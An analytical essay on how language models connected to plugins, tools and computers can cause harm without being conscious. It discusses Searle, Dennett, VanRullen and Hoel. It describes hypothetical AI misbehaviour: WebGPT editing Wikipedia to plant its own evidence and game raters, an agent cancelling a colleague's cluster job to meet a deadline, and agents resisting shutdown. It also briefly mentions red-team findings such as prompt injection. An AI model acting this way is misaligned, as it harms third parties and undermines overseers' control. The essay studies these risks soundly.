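# Giving AI Models Access to Outside Systems: How Harm Can Arise Without Consciousness

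## How a language model comes to act on outside systems

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to produce likely continuations, then usually adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, lets people use such a model through a chat window. A model used this way has few direct effects, because it produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

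That changes when developers connect the model to *outside systems*, meaning any computer, service, account or network beyond the model that it can read from or change. Examples include websites, inboxes, company databases and other people's machines. Many developers now also run the model as an *agent*, in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it completes the task or something stops it.

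Worries about such systems tend to drift towards the question of whether they are conscious, that is, whether they have subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be one. There is a short argument for concern that never touches that question:

1. A connected model selects actions that help to complete the task somebody gave it.
2. Access to outside systems widens the range of actions from which it selects.
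3. Some of the actions that would help to complete the task also harm other people.
4. None of this mentions experience. The description fits a system that feels nothing as well as it fits one that feels something.

Route-finding software shows on a small scale how harm can arise without consciousness. Its task is to get a driver across town quickly. Live data on every side street gives it more routes to choose from, and the one that saves four minutes may send a stream of lorries past a primary school. This happens because the software ranks routes by time and doesn't take the school into account, not because it dislikes the school.

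The conclusion is only that harm can arise this way. How often it does, and how severe it is, depends on which actions the model can take, how well training steers it away from the harmful ones, and who is monitoring it. Here, a system is *goal-directed* if it selects actions according to whether they bring about some outcome and changes them when they fail. A later section takes up the separate dispute over whether language models have goals in any richer sense. This section first explains how a program that only continues text comes to book tables, send email and edit code.

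### A tool call, step by step

The clearest example is the plugin design that OpenAI announced on March 23, 2023. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), starts from the fact that a language model on its own can only emit text. The text may contain good instructions, but another process has to follow them. A *plugin* is a service that comes with a description the model can use to call it. Later products often use the word "connector" for much the same thing. Twelve companies supplied the first plugins, including the travel sites Expedia and Kayak, the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, the workplace chat service Slack, and Zapier, which links thousands of other applications.

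Each plugin consisted of two files, and neither was very technical. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined Kayak's files. One file, the manifest, held the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. The other listed the operations that other programs could request from Kayak's server, with a line of plain English on what each did and what data it needed. One operation searched for flights on a route. Its inputs included the departure city, with a note that Kayak would approximate the city if the request left it out.

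OpenTable's *NEW: ChatGPT restaurant recs, powered by OpenTable* suggests a sample request to customers, in which someone has a date to impress and wants oysters and good cocktails on the Upper West Side of New York. In this report's version, the user also wants a table for two on Friday at seven.

1. The user switches the OpenTable plugin on. ChatGPT's software then places the plugin's description and its list of operations in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives and continues. The user does not see this part. OpenAI's documentation for developers, which one of them quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, called the inserted message "invisible to end users".
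2. The user types the request. The model now has a text that contains a description of a restaurant-finding service followed by a question about restaurants, and the well-rated continuation is a request to that service. This structured request is a *tool call*. It might look like this (the wording is illustrative): `search(area="Upper West Side", terms="oysters, cocktails", people=2, time="Friday 19:00")`.
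3. Separate software, which is not part of the model, recognises the format and sends the request over the internet to OpenTable's server.
4. The server runs the search, exactly as it would for any other program, and sends back a list of restaurants and free tables.
5. The software adds that list to the prompt, as text, and runs the model again on the longer text.
6. The model writes either another call (nothing is free at seven, so it tries eight) or an answer for the user. If it writes another call, steps three to five repeat.

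In 2023 this request ended with recommendations and a direct link to OpenTable, where the user made the booking. If OpenTable had also offered the model an operation that makes the booking, the model's part would have been almost the same. It would have written `book(...)` instead of `search(...)`, the same software would have sent the call, and text would have come back. Whether a call looks something up or changes somebody's records depends on what the server does with it, and the text of the call may not make that obvious.

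Switching on a plugin makes the prompt longer but changes nothing inside the model. *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work* (Cardoso, 2023) showed that the basic idea is simple to implement. Four days after plugins launched, Cardoso, then at Microsoft, published an imitation he had built without any knowledge of OpenAI's code. He pasted the description of a to-do-list service into a prompt and instructed the model to put any request to the service between two markers. An ordinary chatbot program detected the markers, sent the request, and returned the answer to the model in a hidden message. The imitation worked after some trial and error with the prompt's wording.

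He also noticed that, although he had described only one service to the model, it could write a request to any other server on the internet and his program would have sent it. So he added a short list of permitted addresses. Describing a service shows the model what it can usefully call, but does not prevent it from calling anything else. Any such limit has to be in the software that executes the calls, and a developer has to think to add it.

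Iqbal and colleagues point out that because plugins are described in plain language, a model may read a description too broadly or too narrowly, and either can cause trouble. A call to a plugin can also contain information the user never typed. ChatGPT, for example, could include the user's country and state. The model is just writing the call on the user's behalf from whatever text it has, and the user mostly sees the result.

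The design spread because it had real benefits. In *ChatGPT Gets Its Wolfram Superpowers*, Wolfram (2023) asked ChatGPT for the distance from Tokyo to Chicago. ChatGPT had given a wrong figure in January, but with the plugin for Wolfram's calculation service, it wrote a query, received the computed answer and reported it correctly.

### The safeguards of 2023

OpenAI connected its model to outside systems gradually, and its restrictions distinguished reading information from changing it. Two types of web request roughly match this distinction. A GET request asks a server for a page, while a POST request sends the server something to act on, such as a completed order form. OpenAI limited its own web-browsing plugin to GET requests, so it could fetch pages but not submit forms. OpenAI grouped form submission with other "transactional" operations that leave more room for safety and security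 problems.

OpenAI noted that this reduced certain risks without eliminating them. The address in a GET request can carry information to whoever runs the server. The rule that GET requests only read data is also just a convention among programmers, and a carelessly built site may break it by changing its records when a visitor opens a link.

OpenAI's other plugin, the code interpreter, let the model write and run Python programs. The danger was broader because a program can attempt anything the computer allows. OpenAI therefore ran the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's effects. A firewall cut the sandbox off from the internet, and each session had limits on its resources and length. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking internet access made the sandbox less useful but called this the right initial trade-off.

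Third-party plugins were the part of the feature that could act on outside systems, and OpenAI relied on people to check them. If a plugin used POST requests, its developer had to add a step in which the user confirmed the action. OpenAI also reviewed plugins before listing them in its store. Iqbal and colleagues report that a plugin could communicate only with its own root domain, that OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after review, and that the identifiers OpenAI passed to plugins did not let them track a user for more than a day. OpenAI released the whole feature gradually, starting with users on a waiting list.

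Iqbal and colleagues examined the 268 plugins in the store on June 6, 2023, reading their files and trying out the suspicious ones. They judged the restrictions a step in the right direction but insufficient, and called the review process "frail". They found numerous plugins that could allow the kinds of attack they had catalogued. They did not claim that the developers meant harm, and they allowed that bugs, poor security habits or badly defined interfaces could account for what they saw. A badly defined interface can still send a user's data to the wrong place, even if nobody intended it.

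OpenAI had warned that plugins might take "harmful or unintended actions". Before the launch, it had testers from inside and outside the company attack the system. They found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse information that users sent to them. They also succeeded at *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions that a third party has planted in the text it receives (covered in a later section). Many of these risks involve bad actors using the tool against other people, but the same passage of the launch post also mentions mistaken or misaligned actions by the model itself, which the four-step argument is about.

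### WebGPT and the Wikipedia edit

OpenAI's researchers had described that case fifteen months earlier, for a much weaker system. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At every step the model received a written summary of its current state, including the question and part of the current page, and had to reply with one command from a short list: search, click a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, go back or stop. The software ignored any other reply but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions, which was 100 in the evaluations. After browsing, the model wrote an answer with the quoted passages as references. By the definition above, this was already an agent, though a very confined one.

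A model trained only on ordinary text has not learned such commands, so people first demonstrated them in about 6,000 examples. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The researchers used this prediction as a score to pick the best of many attempts and, in some experiments, for *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Raters preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

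Raters were instructed to look for answers supported by trustworthy references. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in forms on websites could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer, then cite the article. The model could discover this by accident during reinforcement learning, even if no human demonstrator had ever done it. If the raters could not tell, the answer would score well and training would make the behavior more common.

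This is an unusually clear example of the argument. The model's task is to give a well-supported answer, and vandalising an encyclopedia helps it do that. The edit harms the encyclopedia's readers, who have nothing to do with the exchange. Scores and available actions are enough to explain the edit, so nobody needs to suppose that the model wishes to deceive anyone, let alone that it experiences anything.

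Nakano and colleagues judged the actual risk from WebGPT to be very low. The model could only send searches to Microsoft's Bing and follow links that already existed, so it could not edit Wikipedia, for example. They granted that a capable enough system might find a way to widen its own permissions, but thought WebGPT was far too weak for that. As models grew more capable, they wrote, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them access to the web, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to detect early on if a model was exploiting its access.

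Jacob Hilton, who led the project with three others, extended the example in remarks for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an explainer for general readers. He imagined a distant successor, "GPT-10", that its developers had accidentally trained to trick people. It edited the page, then showed the user the edited version as its source. That scenario is speculative, but the 2021 case requires only a form, a score and some luck during training.

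OpenAI's 2023 choices make good sense when compared with WebGPT. The GET-only browser kept WebGPT's main protection because it could not submit forms, such as the one needed to edit Wikipedia. The problem was OpenAI's other launches on the same day.

### What the critics objected to

OpenAI had kept the code interpreter off the internet and the browser from using forms, but had then invited third parties to supply plugins designed to take actions. Critics noticed this combination immediately. Some acknowledged that isolating the interpreter was a real restriction, but only as long as nobody used a different plugin to get around it. Critics commented on Zapier in particular because a user could connect it to private documents and accounts.

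In the launch post, OpenAI described third-party plugins as the "safety-first" way to connect its models to the outside world. The description is partly justified, because a plugin offers only a fixed list of operations that its developer has chosen, which is much narrower than an open network connection. A model that can call only `search` and `book` cannot scan a stranger's computer for weaknesses. But the protection weakens as the list grows, and a plugin that relays requests to thousands of other applications has a very long list.

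Researchers who worried about advanced AI had often suggested keeping it in a "box", with written text as its only output, so that a person always stood between the system and any action. In *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called plugins a direct contradiction of that idea and a risky precedent for later, more autonomous systems. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier and through it to more than 5,000 applications. The Center thought OpenAI's move had probably put competitive pressure on Anthropic, which is plausible, but it offered only the timing as evidence.

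*ChatGPT Plugins*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong that spring, granted that GPT-4 might not be able to destroy civilisation but predicted that a few more versions of the model and the right combination of plugins could produce an agent capable of catastrophe. It added that businesses would soon depend on plugins too heavily to switch them off. One commenter made a less dramatic point that has held up better. The commenter argued that plugins were very risky even if the model became no more sentient, malicious or agentic, because it made mistakes and could now make them with people's email, files and money.

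Before plugins, a programmer with paid access to GPT-4 could already run the model in a loop with any software, and some had. Plugins made this easier, opened it to people who could not write code, and made it normal to give a model access to one's accounts. They increased the number of models with access to outside systems and the extent of that access, but did not introduce a new kind of danger.

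### From plugins to agents that use a computer

In June 2023 OpenAI released *function calling*, which let developers run the plugin loop themselves, in OpenAI's place. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about these systems, described how it works. A developer sends the model a formal description of one or more functions (named operations in a program), and the model returns a structured request to run one of them. The developer's code then runs the function and sends the result back to the model. Willison noted that this amounts to a known technique called ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, except that OpenAI had now trained its models specifically to do it.

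Not all of the safeguards on ChatGPT plugins carried over to function calling. OpenAI reviewed plugins for its store, and those that made POST requests had to include a confirmation step. For function calling, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* only suggested that developers use trusted tools alone and ask the user before an action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. It also acknowledged that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct a model to perform unintended actions. A developer who wanted a model to run unattended overnight could still leave out the confirmation step.

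Even where products still asked for confirmation, the requirement became adjustable. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, shows the user what data it is about to send to a plugin and asks for permission. According to Microsoft's *API plugin confirmation prompts*, the user can normally choose "always allow" for GET requests, but not for requests that create, change or delete things. This follows the 2023 distinction between reading and writing. But the plugin's developer can override these defaults for individual operations, and the developer may be the party that gains most from a purchase with few interruptions.

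Iqbal and colleagues record that OpenAI's original plugins became "Actions" inside customised versions of ChatGPT, with a similar structure. OpenAI later reused the word "plugin" with a broader meaning. Its *Plugin architecture* (August 2026 version) defines a plugin as a package that people install in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's agent for programming work. The package can contain *skills*, an *MCP server*, or both. Skills are folders of written instructions and supporting files that tell the model when to use a procedure, which steps to follow and what a successful result looks like.

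MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common format in which services offer their tools to models. An MCP server is a program that the plugin's provider runs. It lists the tools that the model can call, the form of their inputs and outputs, and the login and permissions they require, and it returns the results as data and text that the model can use. In the restaurant example, the server does the job of the two 2023 files and the software behind them. Because the format is shared, a company that has connected its service to one firm's models has done much of the work of connecting it to another's. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected open standards to emerge for this purpose, and by August 2026 OpenAI's *Plugins*, the index to its documentation, included a guide to converting plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into plugins for OpenAI's products.

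The same index lists specifications for product checkout and for fitting a reservation service into a "Reserve" flow within ChatGPT. The request for a restaurant table, which in 2023 ended with a link to another website, can now continue towards a booking in the chat.

A model can now act on a service without the service's cooperation. In July 2026, the plugins that OpenAI featured on the front page of *Plugins* included one that controls applications on a Mac and one that controls the web browser Chrome. A model that operates a browser can use the same buttons and forms as people, so the site does not have to supply a manifest or a list of operations. In 2021, WebGPT could not edit Wikipedia because its browser had no command for filling in a form, but a model that controls Chrome has that command. The remaining safeguards against such an edit are the model's training, its instructions,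 any confirmation the product requires, and the vigilance of Wikipedia's volunteers.

By late 2026, the ordinary products of a leading company offer reading, writing, buying, programming and control of a whole desktop, though the documentation doesn't show how many customers leave all of these switched on. OpenAI no longer presents write access as the exception. Its *Security & Privacy* states that plugin tools can access user data and take write actions. It tells developers to request only the access they need (a rule security engineers call *least privilege*), to use confirmation prompts for destructive actions, and to assume that malicious inputs will reach their servers. A later section examines how well such restrictions work.

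OpenAI's full plugin documentation calls for tools to be safe to retry where possible, and otherwise to state that a retry may repeat the effect. This matters because an agent working in a loop tries again after an error, since retrying is often how a task gets completed. If the agent's first restaurant booking went through and only the reply was lost, the restaurant now holds two tables for the same couple on a Friday night and turns other people away. Every component did roughly what its designer intended. The harm is very small, but it has the same structure as the Wikipedia edit.

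### Levels of access

A product may combine several kinds of access, and "connected to the internet" can mean anything from using a search box to holding the keys to a company's servers. The two highest levels of access are running code on a networked machine and holding a *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. A plugin's operations are written down in advance, so a reviewer can read the list, but a model that can run its own code on a networked machine can compose operations that nobody listed. A credential goes further, because the other system will treat the model's requests as those of the credential's owner.

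Combining levels of access also lets a model do more than each level allows alone. A model that can both read a private document and send messages can post the document somewhere, while a model with only one of these abilities can disclose little. The rows below therefore give the minimum that each kind of access allows, assuming the software around the model works as its makers intended.

| Level of access | Example | What it lets a model change |
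|---|---|---|
| Read | WebGPT's text browser; the GET-only browser of 2023 | Very little directly. Other people's servers receive its requests, which can carry information out in the address. |
| Compute | The 2023 code interpreter | Files and programs inside the sandbox, and nothing outside it for as long as the isolation holds. |
| Write through a service | A booking, an email, a purchase, or an application linked through Zapier | Whatever the listed operations change: reservations, messages, orders, documents. |
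| Run code with a network | A programming agent on a machine with internet access | Anything on the machine that its permissions cover, and any system on the network that accepts its requests, including by operations that nobody listed. |
| Hold credentials | A GitHub token; a browser in which the user has logged in | Anything that the owner of the credential may change, under the owner's name: code, records, payments, and sometimes other people's access. |

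## Why harm does not require consciousness

Pursuing an outcome, being conscious, having feelings and holding a grudge are separate properties, and the four-step argument requires only the first. Its last step is often the hardest to accept because these properties occur together in humans. A burglar, for example, is conscious, can feel fear or satisfaction, pursues a plan, and may hold a grudge against the homeowner. Someone who sees one of these properties in a machine naturally expects the rest.

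The dispute over AI consciousness is about subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. They distinguish it from access consciousness, in which information guides a system's reasoning and actions, whether or not the system experiences anything. The neuroscientist VanRullen (2025) points out in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* that most recent AI systems trivially have something like access consciousness, because the results of some of their computations serve as inputs to others.

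*Sentience* is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with imaginary beings that the philosopher David Chalmers calls Vulcans, who are conscious but not sentient because their experiences are never pleasant or unpleasant.

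*Goal-directed behavior* is selecting actions by their results. Engineers call a program that does this an agent. This can cause confusion because philosophers often reserve "agency" for beings that act on reasons and can be held responsible for their actions. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) warns that claims about the moral value of AI agents may rest on confusing these two meanings.

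*Malice* is wanting to hurt someone for the sake of hurting them. Plenty of serious harm happens without it. For example, most drivers who injure a pedestrian did not want to hurt anyone.

### Inputs, selection and outputs

Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a report by eight in the morning. The report's calculations run on a computing cluster that several teams share, and the agent's job is ninth in the queue.

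The model receives text containing the request, the current time, and a list of queued jobs with their estimated finish times. It then computes the probability of each possible continuation. Training has raised the probability of continuations that get tasks finished, and one of these is a command to cancel a colleague's job. The software around the model sends that command to the cluster, which checks that the agent's account has permission to cancel jobs and then cancels the job. The colleague loses 72 hours of computing, and the report is ready on time.

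That fully explains how the harm came about. The cluster received the same command whether the agent felt impatient or felt nothing.

The account doesn't show that a real model would send the command. A well-trained model might ask first, wait, or report that it could not meet the deadline. But different training, and perhaps a different instruction in the input, would explain that better behavior in the same way.

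### A thermostat, a chess program and a missile

Simpler machines are a useful check, because hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. If it hangs in a draughty hall, it may run the boiler all night and overheat a baby's room upstairs. It only just counts as goal-directed, because it chooses between two actions based on a target temperature but has no other action available when heating fails because someone left the front door open.

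In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Häggström describes how a chess program can acquire aims that no programmer gave it. Part of the program assigns a value to each position it considers. The program tunes the numbers behind those values by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the changes that seem to win. It might end up giving a high value to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although nobody programmed it to.

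A chess program is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes one that could hurt people. In its example, a person is trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to produce and how good it is at producing them, not about whether it truly "plays chess."

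The best-known example is a heat-seeking missile. It appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which *Introspective Awareness and the AI Sentience Trap* attributes to the physicist Max Tegmark. The missile senses an aircraft's heat, steers towards it, and corrects its course when the aircraft turns. The simplest explanation is that the missile has the goal of hitting its target. Tegmark uses "goal" narrowly, to describe only the machine's behavior, and he points out that someone being chased by such a missile would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals.

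I think the missile shows that goal-directed behavior can kill without conscious experience, but it doesn't show how goal-directed language models are. Engineers give a missile one type of target and one way of acting, while a language model gets its task from written instructions and may misread them or give up halfway. Experiments are needed to find out how persistently agents pursue tasks.

### Why competence matters

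MIRI quotes a reply to sceptics in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, says his main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on whatever objective people gave the system.

Russell explained how decisions that serve a system's objective well can be bad for people. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about.

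The computing cluster shows why. Let *T* be the number of hours until the report is ready and *L* the hours of other people's computing that the agent destroys. An agent that takes some account of other people might minimise

*T* + *wL*,

where *w* is the weight it gives to their losses. If cancelling the job gets the report done 4 hours sooner and destroys 72 hours of work, the total changes by −4 + 72*w*. Cancelling looks worthwhile only if *w* is below 1/18. If the objective leaves other people out, *w* is zero, and cancelling looks worthwhile even if it saves a single minute. A more competent agent finds more such trades. The word "often" in Russell's claim matters, though, because there is no pressure on a neglected variable unless changing it helps with the objective.

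Language models don't normally calculate a sum like this one. But their training determines, in effect, how much weight other people's interests have in what they select, and developers try to make that weight, *w*, large. Because *w* describes behavior, one can ask how large it is without asking what the system feels.

Software can also cause damage simply by acting quickly and incorrectly. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose defective code made millions of automated trading decisions over 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million before tax. The programs had access to a market and did something their programmers did not intend, and nobody looked for a motive in them.

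### Searle's objection

The American philosopher John Searle thought this way of talking was mistaken. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presents his argument with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The answers read like a native speaker's, yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce *intentionality*, the property of a thought being about something.

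In October 2014 he applied this to AI risk in a review called "What Your Computer Can't Know". One of the books under review was *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argues that machines far more capable than people could pose a grave danger. Searle's reply ran roughly as follows:

1. Computers manipulate symbols, and that alone does not give them beliefs, desires or motivations.
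2. People who fear that a superintelligent computer will set out to destroy humanity are attributing a malicious motivation to it.
3. Such a motivation would have to be real, and without consciousness it cannot be.
4. So computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger.

Searle also distinguished between observer-independent and observer-relative things, as The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. Mountains and molecules are observer-independent because they exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage are observer-relative because they depend on people's attitudes. Searle considered a machine's computation observer-relative. In his view, a computer processes "information" only in the sense that people treat its electrical states as information, and even Deep Blue did not literally play chess.

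Searle may be right that computers have no real motivation, but it doesn't follow that they pose no real danger. He himself allowed that appropriate behavior is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies airplanes is conscious. Such a computer could also crash an airplane without being conscious.

The computer scientist Hibbard (2014) made the same complaint within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*. He thought Searle had the matter backwards, since the danger lies in what a machine does and malicious motivation is irrelevant to many of the ways it could go wrong. MIRI adds that Bostrom never assumed otherwise. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly takes no position on whether such a machine would have experiences, and in a footnote he calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns.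 So the second step of Searle's argument misdescribes Bostrom's position.

Häggström made the same argument while granting everything Searle said about minds. Searle had accepted that a program could in principle duplicate the complete outward behavior of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", with the *z* standing for zombie. Since a person can form a new desire to harm someone, the duplicate can form a new z-desire to do so. Predictions about what happens next are the same whether the duplicate has desires or z-desires, and if it acts on the z-desire, the victim is just as badly off.

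### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, gave a more general answer decades earlier in his paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) and his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He asked how people predict what a complicated thing will do, and described three methods.

Someone taking Dennett's *physical stance* predicts a thing's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's examples included chess computers and thermostats. A player facing a strong chess program cannot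 track its circuits or code, but can predict fairly well that it will see the threat to its queen and "want" to save it.

The agent on the cluster is a similar case. Its physical state includes billions of numbers that nobody can follow by hand, and the design stance helps less than usual because engineers did not write its behavior line by line. But if we attribute to it the goal of finishing the report by eight and the information that a colleague's job is in the way, we can predict that it may cancel the job, and we can withdraw its permission to do so before it starts. This prediction is useful whether or not the goal is "real" in Searle's sense.

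Dennett went further and held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. Searle rejected that view. The reply to Searle about danger requires only that the predictions work, so it doesn't depend on Dennett's stronger claim.

Predictions based on the intentional stance do not always work, because the stance assumes a reasonably rational system. A language model may solve a difficult problem and then repeat the same failing command many times, which would surprise someone who treated it as a shrewd planner. Because the stance is a tool for prediction, a poor record of predictions is a reason to stop using it.

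### What survives of Searle's objection

Searle's objection still applies to some careless claims. If someone says that computers will come to hate people and rebel, it is fair to ask where the hatred would come from. In the Hedgehog Review, Ned O'Gorman worried that people already treat computers as though they had beliefs and desires, which he thought a more pressing problem than superintelligence. This worry also has force, because a company that can say "the AI decided" may escape questions about what the company itself did.

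Searle also had a point about where goals come from. He could easily imagine robots that a conscious mind had programmed to kill. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises his view as being that computers endanger people only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fires or nuclear reactions. The goals and permissions of today's agents do largely come from people. A user writes the task, a company chooses what to reward in training, and an administrator grants the permissions, so there are people to hold responsible.

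Fire can also cause harm without anyone misusing it, as when a bonfire lit to burn leaves spreads to a neighbour's barn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend, despite their good intentions. In the cluster example, people supplied the goal of producing a report, but not the step of cancelling somebody's work. An agent may also adopt instrumental sub-goals, which it pursues because they help with another goal.

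### Would consciousness change the risk?

Harm does not require consciousness, but consciousness could still make harm more or less likely. VanRullen discusses this question at length for the extreme case of AI that could wipe out humanity because its own goals are misaligned.

VanRullen first separates consciousness from intelligence. Following the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, he defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The two need not rise together in machines, though people expect them to because more intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives. VanRullen argues that, as a first approximation, the risk increases with intelligence and does not depend on consciousness.

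VanRullen supports this with a thought experiment about a method that, like the fairy's wand in *Pinocchio*, makes an existing AI system conscious but leaves its intelligence unchanged. Applied to a system of low intelligence, it would produce a conscious system of low intelligence, and it is hard to see how that would cause a catastrophe. VanRullen rates current systems low on both dimensions, which he admits is controversial for intelligence. That rating looks harder to defend in late 2026, but his main point doesn't depend on it, because a very capable agent made conscious this way would be as dangerous as before.

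VanRullen quotes Russell's reverse version of this argument. Suppose an analyst reads a program's code and finds that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious gives the analyst no reason to change that prediction.

Both thought experiments assume that the system's behavior stays the same. They show that consciousness and danger are different things, and that making a system conscious does not automatically make it more dangerous. They cannot show that a real method of making a machine conscious would leave its behavior unchanged, and VanRullen goes on to consider ways it might not.

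Consciousness might lower the risk. If empathy means sharing another being's feelings, a system needs feelings to have it, and a system with empathy might avoid hurting people without being told to. VanRullen cites the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who calls machines without empathy "sociopaths", and mentions two companies that aim to promote artificial consciousness partly for this reason. He claims only that consciousness could help, and notes that humans are conscious and have still produced nuclear weapons and global warming. In the earlier formula, empathy might raise *w*, but so might ordinary training.

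Consciousness might also go along with higher risk. Some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, may be available only to conscious systems. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", a phrase he adapts from Ken Mogi. Companies competing to build more capable machines would then build conscious ones, deliberately or by accident, and the most dangerous machines would all be conscious, though the danger would still come from what they could do. If the hypothesis is true, it also limits what systems without consciousness can do, which is mildly reassuring about the very worst outcomes. That limit does little to protect the colleague whose job is running on the cluster, since a system far below human-level intelligence can cancel it.

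Mistakes about consciousness can also lead to harm. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious may harm themselves or others to protect what they think are its interests. VanRullen suggests that an otherwise harmless system might turn against people who wrongly deny that it is conscious and mistreat it. For simplicity, he assumes that the system's experiences can feel good or bad, so this scenario concerns sentience as well as consciousness.

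### Hoel's case for AI that knows it is not conscious

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the most direct case that the absence of consciousness would itself be a safety feature. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) proposes AI systems that no plausible theory of consciousness could apply to. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", and "qualiaphobic" is modelled on "hydrophobic", which describes substances that repel water.

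One of Hoel's reference points is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output in a single step. Most theories base consciousness on what happens inside a system, and almost nothing happens inside a lookup table. He wants engineers to make neural networks more like such reference points until there is good reason to say the result is not conscious.

The safety argument concerns what a system would do if it had a *justified belief* in its own lack of consciousness:

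1. Many people hold that a being's interests matter morally only if it is conscious.
2. A system with a justified belief that it is not conscious has no welfare of its own to weigh against the interests of people.
3. So it has no "self-centered" reason to resist when people shut it down, retrain it or replace it.

Hoel adds a stranger danger, which he considers neglected: an AI system could come to see itself as a utility monster. A utility monster is a hypothetical being from philosophy that gains so much more from resources than anyone else that a simple utilitarian would give it everything. An AI system that believed it was conscious and that its experiences outweighed human ones might conclude that it ought to favor AI over people in every case. It could reach that conclusion without malfunctioning, by following a moral theory that some people accept.

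If AI systems come to act on moral reasoning, this seems to me a real contribution, because it would rule out some reasons for resisting people, though fewer than it first appears. In the same reply to sceptics, Russell predicted that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Those reasons don't depend on the system's welfare.

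Suppose an administrator tries to stop the agent on the cluster at three in the morning. One possible reason for the agent to resist is that being switched off would be bad for it. Hoel's proposal removes that reason. Another is that the report will not be ready by eight if the agent stops, which is true even if the agent is certain that it feels nothing. To deal with this second reason, developers have to train the agent to accept interruption or make sure that it cannot prevent one.

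Hoel accepts much of this. In a footnote, he says a non-conscious system might still resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, such as the greater good. He expects clarity about who can suffer to make goals "more obvious and robust", and so to somewhat reduce even reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. But he acknowledges that reward hacking might still let a system's abilities outpace attempts to control it, and that undetectable deception and human misuse would remain possible.

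I doubt that a firm belief that only the human raters were conscious would reduce reward hacking much. If WebGPT had edited Wikipedia to plant its own evidence, its answer would have scored well because the raters could not tell that the model had planted it. The belief would not have changed the score.

The proposal also depends on proof that does not yet exist. Hoel says that present systems may already lack consciousness, but that the benefits don't follow unless this is proven.

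### Being conscious, saying so, and knowing one's situation

Hoel's argument depends mostly on what a system believes about its own consciousness. A conscious system that wrongly believed it was not conscious would have the same reasons to comply as a system that believed this correctly. A non-conscious system might protest when someone tried to switch it off if it wrongly believed it was conscious. Predicting a system's behavior would therefore require knowing what it represents about itself, which may differ from the truth.

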